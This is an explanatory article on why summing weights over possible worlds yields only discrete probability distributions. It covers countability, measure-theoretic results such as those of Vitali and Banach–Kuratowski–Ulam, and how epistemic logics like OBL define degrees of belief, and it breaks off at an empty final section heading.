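# Discrete degrees of belief over uncountably many possible worlds

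## What are possible worlds, degrees of belief and discrete distributions?

A degree of belief is a number that measures how strongly an agent believes something, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists often model degrees of belief using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The modeller gives each world a non-negative weight, and the agent's degree of belief in a sentence is the sum of the weights of the worlds where it is true. This works well with finitely many worlds. But even simple languages have uncountably many worlds, more than any list can hold, and only countably many of those can have positive weight. Adding up weights can therefore represent only discrete distributions, which are probability distributions that put all their probability on countably many individual worlds.

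*Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI* (2023) describes the method as one of the simplest and most widely studied ways of putting degrees of belief into logic. In *Concerning Measures in a First-order Logic with Actions and Meta-beliefs*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) trace the combination of logic and probability in AI to a 1986 paper by Nils Nilsson, and mention earlier algebraic work by Rudolf Carnap and Haim Gaifman.

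### Worlds and propositions

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a possible world specifies only the features that matter in the context. If the question is who will be the next mayor of Vienna, a world need not include whether that person is left-handed. The entry introduces the idea with a giant library that holds the complete history of every possible reality, but worlds need not be that detailed.

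Possible worlds can be defined exactly using a formal language. Some of the language's sentences are atomic, meaning they contain no smaller sentences. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every atomic sentence. The ordinary rules for "not", "and" and "or" then determine the truth value of every sentence built from the atomic ones.

For two tosses of a coin, the atomic sentences are "toss 1 lands heads" and "toss 2 lands heads", and there are four worlds, HH, HT, TH and TT. An agent that suspects the coin is heavily biased but has no idea which way might give these worlds the weights 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Its degree of belief that toss 1 lands heads is then 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and its degree of belief that the two tosses match is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The weights need not sum to 1 at the start, since weights of 4, 1, 1 and 4 give the same degrees of belief once the modeller divides them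 by their total.

A proposition is a set of worlds. "The tosses match" corresponds to the set {HH, TT}, and its negation to the remaining worlds, {HT, TH}. "And" corresponds to the intersection of two sets, and "or" to their union. Two sentences that are true in the same worlds express the same proposition, so an agent modelled this way must believe logically equivalent sentences to the same degree, even when the equivalence is hard to spot.

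### More worlds than any list can hold

A language with n atomic sentences has 2ⁿ possible worlds, which is a finite number. Liu and Belle (2026), in *Epistemic Modal Logic Meets Algebraic Model Counting*, work in this finite setting. Many logics have infinitely many atomic sentences. Belle, Lakemeyer and Levesque (2016), in *A First-Order Logic of Probability and Only Knowing in Unbounded Domains*, present OBL, a logic of degrees of belief whose language has a name for each of infinitely many things. If those things are coin tosses, the single predicate "lands heads" yields a separate atomic sentence for each toss, and a world fixes the result of every toss in an infinite series.

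A set is countable if its members can be arranged in a list, possibly an endless one, in which every member turns up after finitely many steps. Some infinite sets are countable, including the whole numbers, the fractions, and the set of all series of tosses that contain only finitely many heads. A list of these series can start with the one that has no heads, followed by the one whose last head falls on toss 1, the two whose last head falls on toss 2, the four whose last head falls on toss 3, and so on.

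The set of all series is not. In 1891 Georg Cantor, in *On an elementary question in set theory*, proved this with endless sequences of two symbols, m and w, which can just as well stand for heads and tails. Suppose somebody offers a list that is meant to contain every series. It might begin like this:

| | Toss 1 | Toss 2 | Toss 3 | Toss 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series 1 | **H** | H | H | H | … |
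| Series 2 | T | **T** | T | T | … |
| Series 3 | H | T | **H** | T | … |
| Series 4 | T | T | H | **H** | … |
| New series | T | H | T | T | … |

Reversing each entry on the diagonal gives the new series. It differs from series 1 at toss 1, from series 2 at toss 2, and from every series n at toss n, so it is a series of tosses that appears nowhere on the list. Adding it at the top does not help, because the same argument produces another series missing from the longer list. No list contains every series, which means that the set of all series is uncountable.

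A countably infinite set of atomic sentences thus gives uncountably many worlds. A language that describes even a single real-valued quantity, such as a person's height, also has uncountably many, because it has at least one world for each value, and Cantor had shown earlier that no list can contain all the real numbers in an interval.

### Measures

In probability theory, the general way to spread belief over a set of worlds is to assign probabilities directly to sets of worlds, rather than starting with single worlds. Let W be the set of all worlds. The modeller chooses which subsets of W receive a probability, and these are called the measurable sets. They must form a σ-algebra, which is a collection that contains W, the complement of each of its members, and the union of any countable family of its members.

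A probability measure P assigns a number to every measurable set. The 2016 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* gives the axioms, which go back to the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov:

- P(A) ≥ 0 for every measurable set A.
- P(W) = 1.
- If A and B have no world in common, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).
- If no two of the sets A₁, A₂, A₃, … have a world in common, then the probability of their union is P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + …

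The last of these is countable additivity. For a fair coin, the probability that the first head falls on toss n is 1/2ⁿ. The probability that it falls on an even-numbered toss is therefore 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, which equals 1/3.

Countable additivity also excludes some distributions. One example is a lottery that draws one whole number, with every number equally likely. If each number had the same positive probability, the probabilities of enough numbers would add up to more than 1. If each had probability zero, the total would be zero, although some number is sure to come up. The axiom therefore rules out this lottery, but requiring additivity only for two sets at a time allows it. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) keep the axiom in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, partly because it makes results about the long run much easier to obtain, but they report that some critics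 reject it because real experience is always finite.

With a discrete distribution, every set of worlds can be measurable, since the probability of any set is the sum of the weights in it. This isn't possible for some other distributions. On the standard axioms of set theory, for example, nobody can assign a length to every set of real numbers in a way that is countably additive, gives intervals their ordinary length and leaves a set's length unchanged when the set is shifted along the line. For the coin, it is enough to make "toss n lands heads" measurable for every n. Each single series of tosses is then measurable too, because it is picked out by countably many conditions, one for each toss, saying whether it lands heads or tails.

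### Discrete, continuous and mixed distributions

The three kinds of distribution are easiest to see in a language that describes only one real-valued quantity, h, so each world is a value of h.

A discrete distribution puts all its probability on countably many individual worlds. *A Logic of Only-Believing over Arbitrary Probability Distributions* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of probability 0.5 on h = 1 and 0.5 on h = 2. The worlds with positive probability form the distribution's support, here {1, 2}. The support can also be infinite, as in the Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for counts of events. It gives positive probability to each of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and these probabilities shrink fast enough to sum to 1.

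A continuous distribution, in the sense used here, gives each individual world probability zero (textbooks often define the term more narrowly). If probability is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 2, any stretch within it has probability equal to half its length, so the probability that h lies between 0.5 and 1 is 0.25. The value h = 1 lies inside arbitrarily short stretches, so its probability is smaller than every positive number and must be zero. The same holds for every other value. TsviBT (2016), in *Uncountable sample spaces are way too large*, uses this even spread to show what a modeller loses by assigning numbers to points one at a time.

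Worlds that each have probability zero can make up an interval of probability one, because the interval contains uncountably many points and countable additivity applies only to countable families. The axiom rules out the whole-number lottery because countably many tickets of probability zero have a total probability of zero. Endless tosses of a fair coin behave like the interval. A particular series of results can occur only if the first n tosses match it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. This holds for every n, so each series has probability zero.

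A mixed distribution puts some probability on single worlds and spreads the rest continuously. Feng and colleagues put probability 0.2 on h = 0 and spread the other 0.8 evenly over the interval from 1 to 9. A forecaster might have these beliefs about tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres, with a 20 per cent chance of none and an 80 per cent chance of between 1 and 9. Each unit of length in the interval gets 0.1, so the probability that h is at most 5 is 0.2 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.6. Each exact value in the interval, such as 5, has probability zero.

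As long as every single world is measurable, every probability distribution is discrete, continuous or mixed. Which of these it is depends on what counts as a world. If the language also describes an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses unrelated to h, the agent may still give h = 1 and h = 2 probability 0.5 each. But uncountably many worlds now share each value of h, one for each possible sequence of outcomes, and the 0.5 is spread over them so that every single world has probability zero. The distribution over worlds is now continuous, although the distribution of h is still discrete. When an agent adds up weights, the distribution over worlds is the one that matters.

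### The notation B and K

In the logics of this literature, B(α: r) means that the sentence α is believed with degree r. If the agent has a single distribution P, B(α: r) is true when the set of worlds where α is true is measurable and has probability r under P. For the mixed distribution above, B(h = 0: 0.2) and B(h ≤ 5: 0.6) are true.

Kα abbreviates B(α: 1), meaning that the agent is certain of α. For example, an agent with the mixed distribution satisfies K(h ≤ 9). Kα is read as "α is known", but Belle and colleagues state that they use "knowledge" and "belief" interchangeably. The definition does not require α to be true in the actual world.

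### Countably many sentences

An agent's degrees of belief attach to sentences, and there are far fewer sentences than worlds. A sentence is a finite string of symbols. If the language has countably many symbols, we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, then list the sentences in stages, where stage n adds the new sentences of length at most n that use only the first n symbols. Each stage adds finitely many sentences and every sentence appears at some stage, so the sentences are countable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) uses a numbering of this kind, known as Gödel coding, to treat a probability assignment over the sentences of arithmetic as a function on whole numbers.

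This is still true when the language describes uncountably many things. The logic of Feng and colleagues has all the real numbers in its domain but has names only for the computable ones, those whose digits a computer program could produce. These include π and e, but there are only countably many of them.

So most worlds have no sentence that singles them out. In the coin language without quantifiers ("every", "some"), no world has one, because a sentence mentions only finitely many tosses and leaves all the others open. With quantifiers, some worlds do have one. For example, "every toss lands heads" is true in exactly one world. But countably many sentences can single out at most countably many worlds, and no single sentence distinguishes any of the uncountably many remaining worlds from all the others.

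Cantor's paper ends by proving that for any set there is a larger one, and the same diagonal method shows that there are even more sets of worlds than worlds in W. Most propositions, including some quite ordinary ones, therefore have no sentence that expresses them. The 2016 encyclopedia entry gives the example of a language with a sentence "you should donate at least i dollars" for each whole number i, together with "not" and "and". The proposition that there is no upper limit to what you should donate is a measurable set, the intersection of countably many others, yet no sentence of that language expresses it. The entry calls the choice between sentences and propositions as objects of belief mainly cosmetic, provided that equivalent sentences get equal degrees. That is fair for the logic of "and", "or" and "not", but less so where the number of things to be believed matters, as it does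 for discrete distributions.

An agent has only countably many sentences to form degrees of belief about, so countably many weights might seem enough. This gives discrete distributions some of their appeal. But there are uncountably many worlds, and a discrete distribution gives weight zero to all but countably many of them, although each is a way things could be. Should a theory of belief require an agent's distribution to be discrete, and what follows for the agent if it does?

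## Why can't every world receive a positive weight?

At most ten worlds can have a weight of 1/10 or more, because eleven of them would total at least 1.1, and probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Likewise, for every whole number n, at most n worlds can have a weight of 1/n or more, because n + 1 of them would total at least (n + 1)/n.

Let Wₙ be the set of worlds whose weight is at least 1/n. Every positive number is at least 1/n for some n, so each world with positive weight belongs to at least one of the sets W₁, W₂, W₃, … Each of these sets is finite, so we can list the worlds with positive weight by writing down the members of W₁, then the new members of W₂, and so on. Every world with positive weight appears after finitely many steps, so there are only countably many of them. If there are uncountably many worlds, all but countably many have weight zero.

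For example, if the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, W₂ has one member, W₄ has two, W₈ has three and W₁₀₀₀ has nine.

Starting with weights that do not sum to 1 and dividing by their total doesn't help. If uncountably many worlds had positive weight, at least one of the sets Wₙ would be infinite, since otherwise the list above would contain them all. Any kn worlds from that set have a total weight of at least k. Since k can be as large as we like, the total weight of all worlds is infinite, and we can't divide by it to get positive weights that sum to 1.

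The proof adds up only finitely many weights, so it does not need countable additivity, and dropping that axiom would not allow more worlds to have positive weight. The result also holds for propositions less specific than worlds. If no two propositions in a set can be true together, at most countably many of them have positive probability. Hoek (2021), in *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis*, applies the argument to a spinner that can stop at any angle.

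The proof assumes that every positive number is at least 1/n for some positive integer n. This holds for the real numbers but fails for infinitely small ones, which some philosophers have proposed as probabilities. In 2007, Timothy Williamson argued against using them to avoid the proof's conclusion. According to Mancosu and Massas (2023) in *Totality, Regularity, and Cardinality in Probability Theory*, he held that an endless run of heads has probability zero even if infinitely small probabilities are available.

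### Sums over uncountable sets

A sentence can be true in uncountably many worlds, so "the sum of the weights of the worlds where it is true" needs a definition. An ordinary infinite series adds the terms of a list, and no list can contain uncountably many worlds. Mathematicians instead define the sum over a set A as the least upper bound of its finite sums, which is the smallest number at least as large as the total weight of every finite selection of worlds from A. With the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, every finite selection totals less than 1, but some totals come as close to 1 as we like, so the sum is 1.

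The definition works for sets of any size, but by the counting argument the sum is finite only if at most countably many weights are nonzero. The zero weights add nothing, so the sum is an ordinary series over the worlds in the support.

Norton (2019), in *Uncountable Problems*, writes that adding uncountably many zeros is not a well-defined operation in standard probability theory. The sum is zero if it is defined as the least upper bound of all finite sums, since every finite sum of zeros is zero. But Norton is right that no axiom of probability requires the probability of an uncountable set to equal the sum of the weights in it.

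### Probability without positive weights

The counting argument limits how many worlds have positive weight, but it does not determine their total probability, so it does not show that every distribution is discrete. In the rainfall example, only one value had positive weight, and its probability was 0.2.

Norton describes the standard way to build a continuous distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The modeller starts with the intervals, the sets whose probability matters most, and gives the interval from a to b the probability b − a. The modeller then forms the σ-algebra that these intervals generate. A theorem of Kolmogorov's implies that exactly one countably additive probability on this σ-algebra agrees with the values chosen for the intervals. Single points get probability zero as a result, and the modeller never adds up their probabilities.

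Showing that all worlds have weight zero, and not just some, takes a further assumption. For the spinner, Hoek assumes that no angle is infinitely more likely than any other. Since some angles must have chance zero, all of them must. For independent coin tosses, Hoek points out that the coins need not be fair, as long as the chance of each result of each toss stays below some fixed number less than 1. If that number is 0.9, the argument for fair coins still works with 0.9ⁿ in place of 1/2ⁿ.

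Without such a limit, the distribution can be discrete. Suppose the tosses are independent and toss n lands tails with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. The probability of any tails is at most 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, so the series with only heads has a weight of at least 1/2. The probability of tails anywhere after toss n is at most 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. A series with infinitely many tails has tails after every n, and this bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, so such series have total probability zero. All the probability therefore lies on series with finitely many tails, and there are only countably many of those. The agent's distribution over uncountably many worlds is discrete, even though we did not assume that it was.

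### Complete additivity

Every discrete distribution gives each set of worlds a probability by adding up the weights of the worlds in it. Mancosu and Massas mention the simplest case, a countably additive distribution that puts all the probability on one world.

Discrete distributions also have a stronger property called complete additivity. If no two sets in a family share a world, the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities, even if the family is uncountable. Each world in the support belongs to at most one of the sets, and the support is countable, so only countably many of the sets contain a world with positive weight. The others have probability zero. Adding up the weights set by set regroups the terms of a series of positive numbers, which never changes its total.

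Conversely, suppose a distribution P is defined on all sets of worlds and is completely additive. The set W of all worlds is the union of the single worlds, so their weights add up to P(W), which is 1. By the counting argument, only countably many of these weights are positive. Those countably many worlds have a total probability of 1, so the distribution is discrete. Discreteness and complete additivity are therefore equivalent for distributions defined on all sets of worlds.

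A continuous distribution gives each single world probability zero, so the probabilities of the worlds sum to zero, although the whole set of worlds has probability one. Continuous distributions therefore violate the principle that the probability of a whole is the sum of the probabilities of its parts, if the principle covers uncountably many parts. This is awkward for anyone who accepts countable additivity because of that principle, since it applies just as well to uncountably many parts as to countably many.

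### Vitali sets

A discrete distribution gives every set a probability. In 1905 Giuseppe Vitali showed that a continuous distribution cannot do this if it is countably additive and treats all positions alike.

Suppose a spinner lands on a point of a circle of circumference 1, and rotating a set of points never changes its probability. Two points belong to the same group if the distance between them along the circle is a rational number. Let V contain exactly one point from each group. Rotating V by every rational number q with 0 ≤ q < 1 produces countably many copies of it.

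No two copies overlap, because if they did, V would contain two points from the same group. Together the copies cover the circle, because every point is a fractional distance from the chosen point of its group. So the probabilities of the copies must sum to 1. But the copies are all rotations of V, so they have the same probability. This is the whole-number lottery again, with the copies of V as the tickets, and countable additivity rules it out. Norton also connects the two cases.

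The construction also works for coin tosses. Two series belong to the same group if they differ on only finitely many tosses, and the chosen set contains one series from each group. Instead of rotating this set, we reverse the results of a finite set of tosses in every series it contains. There are countably many finite sets of tosses, so this again gives countably many copies that cover all the worlds without overlapping. If reversing results never changes a set's probability, the chosen set can't consistently be given any probability.

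There is no rule for choosing a point from each group. The axiom of choice, one of the standard axioms of set theory, guarantees only that a set like V exists. Mancosu and Massas say that the argument needs this axiom, and cite a 1970 result by Robert Solovay. Assuming that a certain very large infinite number exists, Solovay constructed a model of set theory without the axiom in which every set of real numbers has a Lebesgue measure, the standard extension of length. *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025) adds that earlier models had this property too. Solovay's advance was to keep a weaker axiom, dependent choice, which allows endless sequences of choices made one after another.

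Vitali's result shows only that a probability measure cannot be countably additive, symmetric and defined on every set all at once. Hoek quotes Bas van Fraassen, who concluded from it in 1991 that requiring measures to be "defined everywhere is unacceptable". Norton similarly writes that an additive measure cannot cover all the subsets of a sufficiently large space. A distribution that puts all its probability on one world is a counterexample to both statements, because it is additive and gives every set a probability.

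Hoek would give up the symmetry, since every real spinner is slightly biased, and also warns that intuitions about rotation are unreliable. For example, rotating the points that lie 1, 2, 3, … radians around a circle by one radian gives the points at 2, 3, 4, …, which are a proper subset of the original points. This is surprising but consistent with the uniform distribution, which gives both sets probability zero.

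### The theorem of Banach, Kuratowski and Ulam

In 1929 Stefan Banach and Kazimierz Kuratowski dropped the symmetry requirement. In terms of probability, they asked whether a countably additive probability can be defined for every subset of the interval from 0 to 1 and give every single point zero (Bartoszyński and Halbeisen state the question in *On a theorem of Banach and Kuratowski and K-Lusin sets*). Banach and Kuratowski proved that this is impossible if the continuum hypothesis is true.

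The continuum hypothesis is Cantor's conjecture that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers (the continuum). Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that it cannot be disproved from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that it cannot be proved from them.

The theorem doesn't use distance or order, so it holds for any set the size of the continuum, including the set of all series of coin tosses. It also rules out mixed distributions. If a countably additive probability on all sets of worlds had a support with probability less than 1, we could remove the support and rescale the rest to total 1. This would give a countably additive probability on all sets of worlds that assigns zero to each world, which the theorem excludes. So if the continuum hypothesis is true, every countably additive probability defined on all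 subsets of a continuum-sized set is discrete.

Hoek's short version of the proof uses functions that assign a positive whole number to each of 1, 2, 3, …. There are as many such functions as real numbers. We say that one function overtakes another if it is larger at all but finitely many places. Under the continuum hypothesis, we can put all these functions in an order that continues past the whole numbers, but in which each function has only countably many predecessors. We go through this order, and at each step we build a new function that overtakes every function reached so far and every one already built. This is possible because there are only countably many to overtake, so we can list them and make the new function's value at place n larger than those of the first n functions on the list. We then pair each world with its own new function. For any function f, all but countably many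 worlds have a function that overtakes f.

Suppose a countably additive probability is defined on all sets of worlds and gives each world zero. Draw a world at random, and let g be its function. Since g(1) is always a whole number, we can choose f(1) large enough that the probability of g(1) reaching it is below 1/4. Choose f(2) in the same way for g(2) with a probability below 1/8, f(3) for g(3) with a probability below 1/16, and so on. The probability that g reaches f anywhere is then less than 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2, so with probability greater than 1/2, g stays below f everywhere. But only countably many worlds have a function that fails to overtake f, and countably many worlds with weight zero have total probability zero. This is a contradiction, so no such probability exists.

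The proof requires every set to have a probability, because a set such as the worlds where g(1) = 5 may be as irregular as Vitali's set.

In 1930 Stanisław Ulam proved, without any extra hypothesis, that no countably additive probability on a set of the smallest uncountable size, ℵ₁, can be defined on all subsets and give each member zero. The continuum hypothesis says that the continuum has this size, so together with Ulam's result it implies the earlier theorem.

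The continuum hypothesis is sufficient for the conclusion but not necessary. Banach and Kuratowski derived their theorem from the existence of a certain infinite table of sets, and Bartoszyński and Halbeisen show that such a table can exist even when the hypothesis is false. ZFC alone does not decide whether one exists. Jureczko (2026) extends the construction to larger infinite sets in *On Banach and Kuratowski Theorem and generalized strong sequences*.

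### If the continuum hypothesis is false

Without the hypothesis, a continuous distribution might be defined on every set of worlds. Whether one exists depends on real-valued measurable cardinals. *A learning problem whose consistency is equivalent to the non-existence of real-valued measurable cardinals* (2020) defines these as infinite sizes κ for which a set with κ members has a probability that is defined on all subsets, gives each single member zero, and gives zero to any union of fewer than κ sets of probability zero. Ulam showed that length on the real line extends to a countably additive measure on all sets of real numbers exactly when there is such a cardinal no larger than the continuum.

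Mancosu and Massas say that a total continuous distribution on the interval makes the continuum real-valued measurable. Hoek says only that some cardinal up to the size of the continuum must be real-valued measurable. The two statements agree if Mancosu and Massas require only countable additivity for real-valued measurability and Hoek requires the stronger condition on unions.

If such a distribution exists, then by results of Ulam and Solovay the continuum is larger than ℵ₁, ℵ₂, ℵ₃ and a great many of the sizes after them. ZFC cannot prove that such a distribution exists, since it is consistent with ZFC (if ZFC is consistent) that there are no real-valued measurable cardinals. Solovay also proved that adding a total continuous distribution to ZFC leads to a contradiction only if adding a "measurable cardinal" does. A measurable cardinal is a size far beyond the continuum that allows a probability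 of the same kind with only the values 0 and 1. *Separable quotients of pointwise function spaces and relative consistency* (2026) warns against leaving out this condition, because ZFC does not prove that measurable cardinals exist. Hoek's main text states that Solovay proved consistency and leaves the condition to a footnote, where Hoek adds that most set theorists would accept it.

Vitali's argument still applies. Hoek notes that for an endless series of coin tosses, a countably additive distribution on all sets of worlds can keep every toss fair and any finite groups of tosses independent. But it cannot make every two propositions about separate sets of tosses independent if those sets can be infinite.

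### Three requirements that conflict

If the continuum hypothesis is true, a modeller with continuum-many worlds has to give up either a probability for every set, countable additivity, or continuous and mixed distributions.

| Keep | Give up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A probability for every set, countable additivity | Continuous and mixed distributions | Weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … on a list of worlds |
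| Countable additivity, continuous and mixed distributions | A probability for every set | Length on the interval from 0 to 1 |
| A probability for every set, continuous and mixed distributions | Countable additivity | Banach's 1923 extension of length to every subset of the interval |

*The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (Regazzini, 2012) describes four open letters from 1930 in which Bruno de Finetti and Maurice Fréchet argued over countable additivity. Fréchet wanted to keep it and accept that some events have no probability, as measure theorists had done after Vitali. De Finetti replied that probability already has a meaning, so its properties need proof and cannot be settled by convention. He started from the requirement that an agent's probabilities must not expose it to a finite set of bets that is sure to lose. This requirement implies additivity for finitely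 many events but not for countably many. Any probabilities that meet it can be extended to any larger collection of events.

De Finetti also argued that leaving out strange sets would not remove the difficulty. His whole-number lottery can be run on the points 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, with probability zero for each point and total probability 1. The line from 0 to 1 can then be divided into the intervals from 1/2 to 1, from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/4 to 1/3 and so on, each including its upper end but not its lower one. Each interval contains exactly one of the points, so it has probability zero, but together the intervals have probability 1. Countable additivity therefore fails here for ordinary intervals. De Finetti also recognized that Vitali had excluded only laws that give equal probability to sets of the same shape, so countable additivity for all events was always possible, as it is with discrete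 distributions.

Hoek defends countable additivity for objective chances with the story of a shaman who claims to draw whole numbers at random, with chance 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ for each number n. These chances sum to only 1/2. A rival theory gives each number twice that chance, 1/2ⁿ. Every draw favours the rival theory by two to one, so three draws favour it by eight to one. Nobody could ever have evidence for the shaman's theory over its rival. This is a good argument about chances, but Hoek grants that most critics of countable additivity have degrees of belief in mind. An agent with no information about which whole number someone has picked may want to treat all the numbers alike, and countable additivity forbids that.

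Hoek also argues that every event has a chance. If a lamp controlled by a hidden random mechanism blinked after 81 of 100 button presses, a statistician would put the chance of a blink at about 80 per cent. But if some events had no chance value, not even zero, Hoek argues, the blink might be one of them, and we could not learn this from any data. Since a spinner gives every single angle chance zero, it follows from Hoek's view that the continuum hypothesis is false.

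A critic can reply that nobody could wire a lamp to blink exactly when a spinner stops in a Vitali set. Hoek answers that if all the events we can observe have chances, the others probably do too, but he admits that the strangeness of the unmeasurable sets weakens this inference. Li (2025), in *Are nonmeasurable sets significant for epistemology?*, argues that the role of such sets in epistemology gives us no evidence about whether total chance functions exist or whether the continuum hypothesis is true.

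An agent whose beliefs attach to sentences doesn't need a probability for every set of worlds. Even when the coin language includes "every toss" and "some toss", the set of worlds where a sentence is true can always be built from the sets "toss n lands heads" by taking complements and countable unions and intersections. The ordinary continuous distribution for a fair coin gives all of these sets a probability. With a discrete distribution, the logician doesn't have to check this, but the agent can have a degree of belief in every sentence without such a distribution.

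## How do epistemic logics define belief by adding up worlds?

A definition of belief that adds up weights must specify what happens when the weights have no sum.

### A robot with a noisy sensor

*Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, 2018; first published in 1999) develops a logic for robots whose sensors and motors make errors. Suppose a sensor is never wrong by more than 2 units, and several readings fall between 2.8 and 3.1. A robot that only tracks which values are possible can conclude that the true value lies between 1.1 and 4.8. Further readings near 3 do not narrow this range, but they should make the robot more confident that the value is close to 3, which degrees of belief can express.

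The logic extends the situation calculus, a formal language for reasoning about actions. Its possible worlds are situations, and each situation is a history of actions from some starting point. The number p(s′, s) is the weight that the agent gives to situation s′ when it is in situation s. The agent's degree of belief in a sentence φ is then a fraction:

Bel(φ, s) = (total weight of the situations where φ is true) ÷ (total weight of all situations)

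Bacchus and colleagues state that adding up worlds restricts them to discrete distributions, because a continuous distribution would require integration.

When the agent acts, the logic multiplies the weight of each situation by the likelihood of each possible outcome. Suppose an agent believes to degree 0.5 that an unbroken object is fragile, and fragile objects break with likelihood 0.8 when dropped. After the agent drops the object, the situation where it is fragile and breaks gets weight 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The one where it is fragile but survives gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the one where it is not fragile keeps 0.5. The agent now believes to degree 0.4 that the object is broken.

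Engineers often model sensor errors with the normal distribution (the bell curve), which is continuous. Bacchus and colleagues replace it with a discrete approximation. If the robot works with two digits, 3.1 stands for every value between 3.05 and 3.15 and gets the probability of that interval.

In an appendix, Bacchus and colleagues define the total weight of a set of situations as the least upper bound of its finite sums. This definition involves all finite lists of situations, so writing it in the logic requires second-order quantifiers, which range over functions as well as objects. If the finite sums grow without limit, there is no least upper bound and Bel has no value. Bacchus and colleagues rule this out with an axiom that the total weight of all situations is a positive real number at the start. They also require the likelihoods of actions that the agent cannot tell apart to sum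 to 1, which keeps the total finite after every action.

The axiom can hold only if at most countably many situations have positive weight, by the counting argument. Belle and Levesque (2018) write in *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* that the approach covers only quantities with finitely many possible values, and they extend it to continuous ones. The definition of the sum is broader than that description, since it allows infinitely many situations to have positive weight as long as their total weight is finite.

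### Finitely many names

In *ESP*, Gabaldon and Lakemeyer (2007) wanted a version without second-order quantifiers and a clear account of what such an agent's knowledge base looks like. According to Belle and colleagues, Gabaldon and Lakemeyer ensured that the sums exist by assuming that the agent only ever encounters finitely many names. These names yield finitely many atomic sentences, and worlds that agree on all of those sentences count as one, so the agent has only finitely many weights to add.

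The drawback is that "every" and "some" range only over these names. If the agent has names for 100 tosses, "every toss lands heads" is true whenever those 100 do, and an agent that considers the coin fair believes it to degree 1/2¹⁰⁰. If the agent had a name for each toss in an endless series, its degree of belief would be zero. Belle and colleagues call such assumptions artificial, and their logic OBL does not make them.

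### Weights and totals in OBL

The language of OBL has predicates, equality, the usual connectives and quantifiers, and countably many names, including one for each rational number. A sentence that begins "for every x" is true in a world if the rest of it is true there with each name in place of x.

A distribution d in OBL is any function that assigns a non-negative real number d(w) to each world w. These numbers need not sum to 1, or to anything at all. Belle and colleagues turn them into probabilities with three conditions, where V is a set of worlds, W is the set of all worlds and r is a number:

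- bound(d, V, r) holds if there are no different worlds w₁, …, wₖ in V with d(w₁) + … + d(wₖ) > r.
- equal(d, V, r) holds if bound(d, V, r) holds and bound(d, V, r′) fails for every r′ < r.
- norm(d, V, r) holds if there is a number b ≠ 0 such that equal(d, W, b) and equal(d, V, b × r) hold.

In words, V weighs at most r, V weighs exactly r, and V has the fraction r of the total weight b.

For example, let wₙ be the world where toss n lands heads and all other tosses land tails. Give w₁, w₂, w₃, … the weights 3/2, 3/4, 3/8 and so on, and give every other world 0. No finite selection of worlds weighs more than 3, so bound(d, W, 3) holds, as does bound(d, W, 5). But finite selections can come as close to 3 as we like, so only 3 satisfies equal. Among the worlds with positive weight, "toss 1 lands heads" is true only in w₁, which weighs 3/2, or 1/2 of the total.

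Let e be the agent's epistemic state, which is a set of distributions. Belle and colleagues write e, w ⊨ α to mean that α is true in world w when the agent is in state e. Their truth rule for belief is:

e, w ⊨ B(α: r) if and only if norm(d, {w′ : e, w′ ⊨ α}, r) holds for every d in e

The set in the middle contains the worlds where α is true. It depends on e because α may be about the agent's beliefs. The actual world w does not appear on the right-hand side, so a sentence such as B(p: 0.3) is true either in every world or in none. If it is true, the worlds where it is true have all the weight, so an agent that believes p to degree 0.3 is certain that it has that degree of belief.

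### When a total exists

Theorem 2 of Belle and colleagues states the result of the counting argument in this notation. If bound(d, W, b) holds for some b, then only countably many worlds have positive weight.

The condition equal mentions only finite selections of worlds. Theorem 4 connects it with ordinary series. If V is infinite and equal(d, V, b) holds, there is a sequence of worlds w₁, w₂, … in V with

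d(w₁) + d(w₂) + d(w₃) + … = b

The sequence lists the worlds in V that have positive weight, adding worlds of weight zero if the list would otherwise end. The partial sums of the weights never decrease, so they converge to their least upper bound, which is b.

Dividing the weights by their total therefore gives a discrete distribution. Belle and colleagues start with arbitrary functions and do not require them to be discrete, but discreteness follows once the values have a total.

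Theorem 6 links the total to the agent's belief in tautologies. Belle and colleagues call an epistemic state measurable if each of its distributions, taken alone, gives every atomic sentence some degree. They prove that a state is measurable exactly when the agent believes tautologies with degree 1. They write this belief as Ktrue, where "true" stands for a sentence such as ∀x(x = x).

For one direction, suppose d gives an atomic sentence p a degree. Then the set of all worlds has a total b ≠ 0, by the definition of norm. A tautology is true in all worlds, so its degree is b/b = 1. For the other direction, suppose the set of all worlds has a total b ≠ 0. Any finite set of worlds where p is true weighs at most b, so the finite sums have a least upper bound b*, and p has degree b*/b.

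The second half of the proof works for any set of worlds, not only the set where an atomic sentence is true. So once the weights have a total, d gives every sentence a degree, however many quantifiers or nested beliefs it contains, and in this sense discreteness makes belief definable.

The language cannot express every degree of belief the theorem covers, because Belle and colleagues allow only rational numbers r in B(α: r), while weights can be any non-negative real numbers. If the fraction for p is 1/√2, norm holds for that number, but no sentence of the form B(p: r) expresses the agent's degree of belief. Their proof treats r as a real number without addressing this restriction.

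### Weights without a total

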